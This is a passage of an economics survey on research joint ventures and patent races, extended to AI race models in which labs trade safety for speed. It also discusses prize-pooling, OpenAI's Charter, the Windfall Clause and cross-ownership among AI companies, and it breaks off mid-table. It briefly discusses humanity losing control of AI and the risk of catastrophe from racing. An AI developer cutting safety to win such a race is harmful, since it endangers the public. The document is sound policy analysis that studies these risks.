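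When the firms compete, both try the six cheapest approaches because neither can risk being left behind. One firm also tries the seventh, and the other tries the eighth. Together they spend $57 million, not counting interest, for an 80% chance of an innovation. A venture can try each of the nine cheapest approaches once for $45 million, without borrowing, and have a 90% chance of success.

The venture widens the search here because borrowing is expensive. If firms could raise money easily, close competitors would often try fewer approaches in a venture than separately, since each gains less from an innovation the other will also use. Brunner and colleagues found that a venture increases the chance of innovation even without financial constraints when competition is soft, meaning that a firm gains more from both firms improving together than from keeping an innovation it already has to itself.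 Knowledge spillovers strengthen the case for a venture, while the prospect of licensing weakens it, because a firm that can sell licences already has more reason to innovate.

Brunner and colleagues found that partners usually profit from a venture that widens the search, except when competition is very intense. They may also profit from one that narrows it, because it saves them money, so firms don't form only useful ventures. In many cases, a venture would fund the same research as a merger. The venture is then better for customers because the firms still compete to sell the result.

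von Graevenitz (2005), in *Integrating competition policy and innovation policy*, compared ventures with licensing in a model that includes duplication but no spillovers. Partners in a venture do less research than would be best for society. Firms that expect to license their results may do too much, because each wants to avoid having to buy a licence from the other. The weaker the competition for customers, the less of a problem the first becomes and the more of a problem the second. A venture is therefore better than licensing when that competition is weak and research offers plenty of opportunities, and licensing is better in the opposite case, even though a venture can save money by closing one of the laboratories.

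### Spending less is not the same as slowing down

Research spending is easier to observe than duplication or delay, but spending can fall while progress either speeds up or slows down. The examples so far include several combinations of changes in spending and progress.

| Change | Research spending | Duplicated work | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories agree on a 36% loser's share | Falls by about two-thirds | Both laboratories stay open | Expected wait rises from 0.72 to 1.85 years |
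| Two firms with tight budgets form a venture to search ten approaches | Falls from $57 million to $45 million | Approaches tried twice fall from six to none | Chance of success rises from 80% to 90% |
| Two firms share all results but set separate budgets | Falls from $93 to $28 per firm | None before or after | Fall in unit cost shrinks from $8.18 to $7.50 |

In the last case, the firms cut their spending by 70% but lose only 8% of the improvement. Someone who saw only their accounts might conclude that they had removed a lot of duplication, even though there was none. Testing whether a real venture slowed discovery requires knowing what its members would have discovered by a given date without it, but studies have mostly measured something easier.

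### SEMATECH and its members' budgets

In 1987, fourteen leading American semiconductor producers, worried about losing market share, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH with a government subsidy of $100 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) used data on all American semiconductor firms to estimate how membership affected research spending, profitability, investment and productivity.

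They tested two explanations of what the consortium was for. It might have committed its members to pay for research that would otherwise leak to their rivals, in which case their spending should rise. Or it might have let them share work that each would otherwise have repeated, in which case their spending should fall. Only the first explanation gives the government a reason to subsidise the consortium, because members who save money by sharing should be willing to pay for it themselves.

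Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly $21 million per member. This supported the sharing explanation. The cut was also about three times the subsidy, so the firms could not have been only replacing their own money with public money.

According to *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), a chapter published by the US National Academies, the study compared research spending with sales from 1971 to 1993 and found a small effect that was only marginally statistically significant. The consortium's members were leading firms that chose to join, so their spending may have changed for other reasons.

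Irwin and Klenow inferred less duplication from lower spending, which is reasonable for a consortium set up to carry out shared research. But even if the estimate is right, the members might also have spent less because each relied on the others, as in Kamien, Muller and Zang's venture without joint budgets, or because they felt less pressure to get ahead. The fall in spending isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, or to determine whether better chips arrived sooner or later.

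### Ventures that lost money

In *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures*, Adams and Link (2017) followed ventures further, from research through to sales. Their data cover 397 firms in 142 ventures that began between 1991 and 2001 with support from the Advanced Technology Program, a federal scheme that ended in 2007. The government paid half the costs and required the firms to answer surveys, including the 2004 one that Adams and Link used.

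On average, revenue from the ventures' new products fell far short of project costs. Many partners failed to protect their intellectual property, which reduced the number of patents. Commercialisation was often late, which discouraged firms from investing more. Each problem could make the others worse. For example, a firm that expects its partner to take its ideas will contribute less at the start.

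Adams and Link blame rivalry between the partners. Many were potential competitors, so they did research together but developed products separately to avoid splitting the revenue. The evidence for separate development is indirect. If partners had developed products together, more money from them should have increased commercialisation, but its effect was, if anything, negative. Adams and Link expect ventures between suppliers and customers to do better, because a car maker, for example, gains when its supplier makes a better part.

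Erkal and Minehart's model similarly predicts that rivals will be more willing to share early results than late ones. The theory behind the 86 laboratory races described earlier also predicts that players who start level will cooperate at first but stop before the last stage if they will compete seriously in the market afterwards. If they can collude in that market instead, they cooperate to the end. Laboratory races are useful evidence because the experimenter can observe each player's effort and progress, which outsiders rarely know for real firms.

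The losses don't show that the ventures were bad for society. The programme was meant for research that firms would not do on their own, because the knowledge would leak and the private return would be low. One would expect many such projects to lose money for their owners, and some may have been worth far more to other firms. A survey in 2004 was also early for a venture that began in 2001. Every venture in the sample had government support, so comparing them can show why some did better than others, but not whether their members would have done better alone.

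Adams and Link attribute the commercialisation delays to conflict inside the ventures, so the delays are not evidence that the partners had agreed to slow down. In their summary of the race models, cooperation makes a given innovation cheaper, while competition brings it to market sooner. The ventures they studied did badly on both cost and timing, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of either problem came from working together.

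Other research measures success by patents. Adams and Link report that Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara, who studied Japanese research consortia, found that a consortium's research budget helped determine how much it patented. This suggests that members have to put enough money into a venture, as the theory of joint budgets would predict. Patent counts are more informative about progress than spending is, because they measure results. But the link between budgets and patents doesn't show whether the same money would have produced more patents, or produced them sooner, if the firms had worked separately.

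### Ventures as cover for collusion

Most of the theory assumes that research partners still compete for customers. Katz and Ordover described several ways a venture could weaken that competition. Rivals who meet to discuss research may also discuss prices or exchange information about costs and demand. If each partner's contribution to the venture rises with its sales, each sale costs the partner more, which encourages all of them to sell less.

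Sovinsky (2022) used a change in antitrust policy to look for evidence of collusion in firms' decisions to join research joint ventures. If the change made collusion less attractive without changing the benefits of joint research, firms interested only in research should have joined as often as before. Instead, the probability of joining fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among petroleum refiners. She concluded that the results were consistent with ventures serving a collusive purpose. Brunner and colleagues also cite work by Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts as evidence that ventures may foster collusion.

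Sovinsky's figures are changes in the probability of joining a venture, so they don't mean that a third or more of all ventures were cartels. A firm might join partly for research and partly for collusion, and leave when the benefit from collusion disappears. The study also doesn't directly measure how much research the ventures did or how quickly.

An industry-wide research venture could be intended either to delay research or to make more of it worthwhile. Katz and Ordover pointed out that firms trying to slow technical progress would want as many members as possible, since an outsider could go ahead without them. But firms that want to stop their discoveries leaking to rivals who haven't helped pay for them also have a reason to include everyone.

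Collusion over prices may increase research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that cooperate in research do more of it when they also sell the product as a monopolist, because they keep more of the benefit. In the example with an 80% spillover, each firm would pay for a cost reduction of $8.46 instead of $7.32, but the firms would also raise the price from $51.22 to $62.38. If antitrust officials broke up the price agreement and left the research venture alone, customers would benefit, but research might slow.

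## 2016 to 2026: race models in which speed endangers everyone

In the models described so far, racing wastes money but doesn't make the discovery more dangerous. Models of AI races add that danger. A lab that hurries has less time and effort to spend on safety, so speed raises the chance of a disaster that would also hurt its rivals and the public.

The risk of catastrophe gives the labs a stronger reason to slow down together than Loury's firms have. When those firms race, part of what each one loses goes to its rivals, but nobody gains the value a catastrophe destroys. The labs in these models still count only their own losses, so even the speed that is best for them as a group may be too fast for the public.

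### Cutting corners to come first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early and influential model of this kind. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

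A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By taking slightly fewer precautions, a team becomes more likely to win, which matters more to it the greater the enmity. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

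safety level = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk. With five teams, the same change only reduces it from 80% to 60%.

Prize-sharing isn't part of this model, but it would act like a reduction in enmity, since a team that will receive some of its rival's winnings has less reason to mind losing. Suppose the two teams care only about the prize, and the winner gives the loser a share s of it. The balance then becomes

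safety level = µ(1 − s) / [2(1 − 2s)]

When µ is 1, giving the loser 20% of the prize reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%, and giving the loser one-third eliminates it. The model doesn't include time, so the added safety doesn't slow the teams down.

Sharing profits can only remove enmity that comes from competing for money. A team may also want to win because it thinks its rivals are careless or would misuse the technology, and a share of their profits would do little to reassure it. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects.

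They also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, nobody takes any risk if capabilities are unknown. If each team knows its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 42%, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead.

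### A race through the dangerous months

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, added time and numerical values to the race model. The paper, dated November 2026, has not been peer reviewed. In the model, three labs start with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these milestones the takeoff period.

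Each lab has a growing supply of computing power, or compute, and chooses what share of it to spend on research that makes its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. A lab's risk of catastrophe at any moment rises with the capability of its models and the speed at which it trains better ones, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab makes all three labs worthless.

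If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Gan models this as a logit contest, in which each lab's chance of winning depends on how far ahead or behind it is. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by eᵏ, where k measures how decisive an early arrival is. He sets k at 0.075, so a month's lead improves the odds by about 8%, and a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of 33%. He assumes that the prize makes up half of the labs' total value, a fraction he calls q. Each lab keeps the rest of its own value whoever wins.

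How fast the labs go depends on what a month of delay is worth. Let V, which stood for the prize in earlier formulas, now stand for the amount by which an extra month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, meaning the catastrophe hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. (A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.)

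Suppose one of N labs speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. The cumulative hazard rises by V/N, because the other labs' research is as safe as before. The lab gains r, the monthly discount rate, from not having to wait, and k(N − 1)q/N from its better odds of winning the prize. It will keep speeding up until the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's racing condition:

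V = Nr + k(N − 1)q

A joint manager would slow down much further, until V equals the discount rate r. Speeding up all the labs together raises the hazard by the full V and can't improve one lab's odds of winning without worsening another's. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the manager accepts a month's delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the same delay only if the reduction is at least 0.083, or 33 times as much.

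| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No contest (a lottery awards the prize) | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Joint optimum | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In this model, labs race because they are competing for a prize and because each ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to its rivals, which Gan calls the hazard externality. How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. If each lab first had to count all the harm its research might do, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for 39% of the possible improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

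The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm behaves as if every benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large. Prize-sharing would remove some or all of the contest but not the hazard externality, so the larger figure applies to labs that don't already have to pay for the harm they do to others. Prize-sharing would achieve less if labs had to pay for that harm.

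### What pooling the prize would do

Gan did not study prize-sharing, but his racing condition makes it possible to calculate the effect. Suppose the labs agree in advance to pool a fraction f of the prize and divide it equally, and the winner keeps the rest. The pooled part no longer depends on who wins, so it becomes part of the value that each lab keeps in any case. Only (1 − f)q is left to compete for, and the condition becomes

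V = Nr + k(N − 1)(1 − f)q

In this condition, pooling half the prize has the same effect as making an early arrival half as decisive, and Gan gives results for that case. The remaining rows of the table come from his other cases and his formula for arrival dates. The last column shows the labs' combined expected value as a percentage of what they would be worth if the technology arrived safely and immediately.

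| Share of the prize pooled | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability | Labs' expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 | 75% | 24% |
| 19% | 25% | 22 | 66% | 32% |
| 50% | 8% | 29 | 49% | 48% |
| 73% | 3% | 37 | 33% | 61% |
| All | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 77% |
| Joint optimum, for comparison | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 79% |

These figures come from an unreviewed model with illustrative numbers, so they are not a forecast. But they suggest that a partial agreement could be useful. In the model, if three labs pool half the prize, the winner still gets two-thirds of it and each loser gets one-sixth. The takeoff period lasts about eleven months longer, and the labs' expected value doubles.

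Sharing a small part of the prize helps less in Gan's model than in the two-laboratory example from patent-race theory. In that example, giving the loser 20% of the prize, which amounts to pooling 40% of it, achieved nearly three-quarters of the possible increase in combined profit. In Gan's model, pooling half the prize achieves about 43% of the possible increase. Pooling the second half also reduces the probability of catastrophe more than pooling the first, by 37 percentage points instead of 26.

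The models also differ on equal splits. An equal split made the two laboratories too slow for their own good because each left costly work to the other. Gan's labs give up nothing by doing research, since he leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. They have no costly work to leave to each other, but each still endangers the rest, so they go slightly too fast even when they share the whole prize equally. Three labs would choose the joint optimum voluntarily only under an unusual contract that gave the winner less than each loser, about 29% of the prize compared with 36%.

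Sharing results would work better than sharing money in this model. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's work would speed up all of them equally. Gan shows that they would then choose the joint optimum. Sharing results without joint budgets also reduced research in Kamien, Muller and Zang's model, but in Gan's model less research is the goal. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this, because labs publish late, withhold some findings and can't stop foreign rivals from using the rest.

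### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan took several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. He assumed that racing labs would spend half of their compute on capability research, then chose k to produce that share. In the model, the contest therefore accounts for all the racing that discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. If labs race for other reasons, perhaps to please today's customers or because each thinks it would be the safest leader, pooling the prize would slow them less than the table suggests.

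The results also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest reduces it to about 10%, while the joint optimum reduces it to 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the contest no longer explains anything, because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would be enough to make the labs spend more than half their compute on research even if they pooled the whole prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, although his figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes a fast takeoff.

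Delay is useful in the model only because safety research makes progress in the meantime. Without that progress, going slowly would prolong exposure to danger, so even a joint manager would not slow down.

The joint optimum is probably too slow to take literally. Labs would spend less than a thousandth of their compute on better models for almost six years, and they would lose only 3% a year by waiting because they have no revenue to forgo. Gan also calculated the best common pace if the labs could accept a delay of at most twelve months. At that pace, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, close to the result of pooling half the prize.

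Sharing can also be compared with safety audits. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of internal controls and outside checks that doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, more safety effort alone would help less than one might expect. If every lab spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would respond to the lower risk by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The same safety effort at the joint optimum would reduce it to 4%. Gan says the model can't be used to judge how well the Accord's audits would work.

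Gan prefers a common rule that limits every lab's research, which he distinguishes from agreements on prices or output. But his model doesn't include customers' choices about what to buy, so it can't show whether they would be better off, and he doesn't claim to show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Like a cap on research budgets, a common rule leaves each lab tempted to exceed it in secret. Pooling half the prize would halve the part of that temptation that comes from the contest.

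### When rivals slow down without sharing

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it, so none can respond when another slows down or speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate that the firms do not control. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a catastrophe that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety does.

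The firms' behavior depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from getting ahead. Suppose, with figures chosen here for illustration, that a firm at full speed increases its own profit at a rate of 60% a year and reduces its rival's at a rate of 50%. Safety advances at half of full speed.

Each firm's profit grows at 10% a year if both race and 5% if both pace. When the catastrophe hazard is below 5% a year, both firms do better racing than pacing, so they race. A leader that slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing gives up 30 percentage points of profit growth a year. If the hazard is above 30% a year, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival did not.

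Between 5% and 30%, either pacing or racing can last, because each firm will do what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up.

This model doesn't include sharing either, but its three cases suggest where sharing could help. When the hazard is low, two level firms would want to keep racing even if they shared all their profits, because racing raises the total. If a catastrophe would hurt the public more than the firms, the public would need some protection other than a contract between the firms. When the hazard is high, the firms already have strong reasons to restrain themselves. Sharing seems most useful at intermediate hazards, where both firms prefer a pacing agreement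 and sharing would reduce the reward for breaking it.

Each firm must also see what the other is doing. AI labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance only after a delay. With the figures above and a hazard of 10% a year, pacing can last only if each firm learns of the other's progress within about 22 months. After a longer delay, a firm would gain more from the lead it could build in secret than it would lose in the race that followed. At a hazard of 20%, pacing could last with a delay of up to six years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

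The later model contradicts the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Teams in the earlier model act only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, knowing that a rival will notice gives them a reason not to start cutting corners. Frontier labs release AI models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the later model seems the better guide to their behavior until they approach a final step that no rival could respond to in time.

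### More labs, and one lab that slows down

In most of these models, having more competitors makes a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed.

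When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Splitting the prize equally should be especially effective here, because no firm would gain anything by being the winner. Each would be left with only the harm it expects from AGI, and so would have no reason to bring it closer.

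In Gan's model, where each additional lab brings its own compute, more labs also make catastrophe more likely. The race takes 28 months with two labs and 18 months with three, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75%. Four labs devote as much to capability research as the model allows, which shortens the race to 15 months and raises the probability to 81%. Going from three labs to two slows the race about as much as pooling 43% of the prize. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which arises when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. Adding teams then makes the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

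The models disagree more about what happens when a single lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the joint optimum, the other two reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this improvement is barely a quarter of what it would be if all three slowed down. If one lab slows only slightly, its rivals hardly react.

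Gan found that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with the value each lab keeps regardless, and speed up if it is small. His three labs are exactly on the boundary. A partial pool shrinks the contested prize, so it would make rivals more inclined to speed up slightly when one lab slows down on its own. Sharing slows the race as a whole, but it may weaken the case for one lab slowing down to set an example.

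An incomplete pool raises a related problem. Suppose two of Gan's three labs share their winnings equally and the third stays out. If the race starts level, each member's incentive to speed up for the prize falls by three-quarters, because half of what it gains goes to its partner and some of that gain came from the partner. The outsider still keeps everything it wins. It could then arrive first, and its research would still endanger the two labs that slowed down.

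The most important labs outside a prize-sharing pool may be in another country. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety, and that humanity could lose control of AI whichever country was ahead. A pool of American labs wouldn't change what a Chinese lab could gain by winning. But Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the possibility of foreign competition alone doesn't show that slowing down in the United States would be pointless.

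### Whether danger discourages anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that labs won't slow down of their own accord, even if the danger is great. Suppose a lab expects its rival to release a dangerous system tomorrow. If a catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first, the lab faces the same expected loss whether it wins or loses. The size of that loss therefore doesn't affect the lab's choice, which depends only on the advantage of winning.

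This reasoning holds only if a lab's own choice makes no difference to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's speed determines how far AI gets ahead of safety, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer, and a large enough hazard ends the race. Gan's labs are in between, because each controls one-third of the danger. If the loss cancels out of a lab's decision, the advantage of winning is the only thing left to influence, and sharing the prize is one of the few ways to reduce it. If a leading lab can make everyone safer by slowing down, accurate information about the danger may partly replace prize-sharing.

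Rivalry might also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compared competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. It found that the advantage of moving first can lead competing firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, so that too few enter. Sharing the prize would reduce premature deployment but could encourage waiting, since a firm that waits would receive part of its rival's profits as well as learning from it.

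### An experiment with safe and unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired up participants and had each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round; the main analysis included 338 people. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if the player later won or tied. Depending on the group, someone who always chose the unsafe option faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

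The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one.

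The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to make more unsafe choices than players who were ahead. But after rounds in which both had played safe, this difference was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated difference was slightly reversed. The researchers had not planned these comparisons before seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

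If the effect is real, it differs from the result of the earlier patent-race experiment, in which followers made the least effort. The likely reason is that effort cost money in that experiment, and a player with little hope of winning would rather save it. Here the faster option paid more right away, and its cost came later and only to players who won or tied. Both incentives apply to AI labs. A lab that falls behind may spend less on research and still be tempted to release what it has with fewer precautions, so a slower race isn't necessarily safer.

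Setbacks in this experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the AI models a catastrophe hurts everyone. Real players might be more careful if they could ruin their opponents as well as themselves, or less careful if they thought an opponent would probably ruin them both anyway. The experiment also kept the rewards for winning and losing the same for all groups. To test prize-sharing directly, researchers would have to make both players share the risk and vary how much the loser receives.

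## 2018 to 2026: proposals and ownership ties that would share the AI prize

An agreement between AI labs can weaken the race for the prize by raising what a losing lab receives or lowering what the winner keeps. It can also merge the labs' research so that they no longer compete. Since 2018, labs and researchers have proposed or set up several arrangements with some of these effects. Only the ownership and revenue ties between companies give a losing lab part of the winner's money, and the companies formed those ties as investments rather than to slow any lab down.

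### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In a race model, that threshold corresponds to a success rate of about 0.35 a year.

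OpenAI's promise would merge the research late in the race, but it includes no payment. If OpenAI fell behind, it would give up its own chance of the prize in return for whatever it could negotiate. Hua and Belfield point out that a company might effectively have to shut down to keep such a promise. OpenAI accepted this because it would regard its mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefited everyone. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI was claiming to feel little enmity towards a careful rival, though investors seeking profits from OpenAI may not share that attitude.

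A rival that believed OpenAI's promise would have an extra reason to hurry, because getting far enough ahead would remove a competitor and gain its help. Grossman and Shapiro's patent on a half-finished invention has the same drawback. OpenAI's conditions reduce the problem, since a reckless rival wouldn't qualify for help. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it would have a lot to lose by deciding that the rival qualified. A rival that was level with OpenAI might never trigger the promise, although rivals race hardest when they are level and near the finish.

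OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival is now doubtful. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles that did not include the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the guide to its work. Yet Altman did not announce that he was withdrawing the promise, and the Charter that contains it was still on OpenAI's website later that month.

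### Paying the world instead of the loser

OpenAI also used to limit how much its investors could earn. Any profit above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so the winner would keep less. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without a limit, the company might be tempted to pursue ever greater profits and release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the limit when it restructured in October 2025, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*.

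O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed something similar for every AI firm. A firm would sign a binding promise to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they became extremely large by historical standards. Their indicative threshold was yearly profits equal to 1% of gross world product (the combined output of all countries), or more than $1 trillion today. For comparison, Microsoft's net profit in the quarter ending September 2026 was $36.6 billion, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The amount due would depend on the firm's profits relative to world output. Firms close to the threshold would donate only nominal sums, and substantial obligations would begin above it.

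The money would go to a separate body, the distributor, which would spend it for the common good. Donating part of the prize affects the laboratories' profits differently from paying a rival. Suppose the two laboratories in the earlier example, competing for a prize of 1, both promise to donate about 18.5% of it if they win. Their success rates fall from 0.70 to 0.57, just as they would if the winner gave the loser 10%. But each laboratory's expected profit falls from 0.304 to 0.243 with the donation, whereas it rises to 0.328 if the winner pays the loser. Self-interest would therefore lead the laboratories to agree to share the prize with each other, but they would need another reason to donate.

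Labs might have a reason to sign such a pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a signatory could gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments. A lab might also care about the causes that receive the money. If it valued them as much as its own profits, the pledge wouldn't make winning less attractive, but the lab would mind losing less to a rival that had also signed, because the rival would donate too.

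The proposal's main purpose was to address the unemployment and inequality that AI might cause, not to slow the race. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that company directors could lawfully sign because a windfall is unlikely and the expected cost of the promise is therefore low. For the same reason, the promise would do little to slow a lab that expected ordinary profits. It would have more effect on a lab that expected AGI to earn a large share of the world's income, since the windfall would then be most of the prize.

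The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, objects in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the Windfall Clause takes effect only once AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. Because of this threshold, labs would also still race for the whole of any prize smaller than a windfall.

### A joint project, or only joint defences

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging rival teams, and others have imagined one international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. A joint project is the most direct way to end a race between its members. If they split both the costs and the prize equally, none of them gains by leaving work to the others.

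Starting such a project could itself cause a race. If each lab's share depended on how advanced its models were when it joined, every lab would have a reason to rush beforehand, so the partners would do better to fix their shares early. They would also have to decide who may sell the result. If each member could develop the shared model further on its own, the members would start a new race from the same position, which was Grossman and Shapiro's main objection to joint ventures. A project limited to one country would also not remove the fear of losing to another.

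So far, the labs have shown more interest in working together to protect themselves than in sharing the prize. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), they wanted to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy American models by training other models on their answers.

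This gives a losing member nothing and leaves the winner with at least as much as before. It may raise the value of winning, because a leader that others can't copy keeps its customers for longer. But a lab with less reason to fear imitators can take more time over its next model. The exchange could therefore speed up or slow down its members, depending on whether they worry more about each other or about being copied.

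Pooling safety research has a clearer benefit, since every lab can use a better method of testing or controlling its models. But it doesn't change who gets the prize. In Gan's model, racing labs responded to more safety work by going faster, which cancelled part of the improvement.

### The companies that own part of their rivals

Some of the largest AI companies already stand to profit if a competitor wins. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the sizes of the main stakes from Anthropic's final prospectus. Amazon owned 14.6%, worth about $161 billion, and Google owned 13.4%, worth about $147 billion. Amazon also held notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it could convert them all into shares.

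Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger but shrinking. It was about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares at the time of the public offering, so it now has a stake in both companies.

All of these stakes are one-way. Google receives 13.4% of what Anthropic's shareholders gain by winning, so Google loses less if Anthropic beats it, but Anthropic has no stake in Google. Anthropic's other shareholders receive a smaller share of the prize than they would without Google's stake, but they also bear a smaller share of the research costs. Google's stake therefore doesn't change how much research would be most profitable for them.

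AI Central's commentary *The “Safety” Cartel* claims that these holdings align the companies' incentives without any agreement. The two-laboratory example can illustrate how much the holdings align them, if both laboratories are equally capable and each controls its own research.

| Arrangement | Success rate of the first laboratory | Success rate of the second | Expected wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
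| No sharing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
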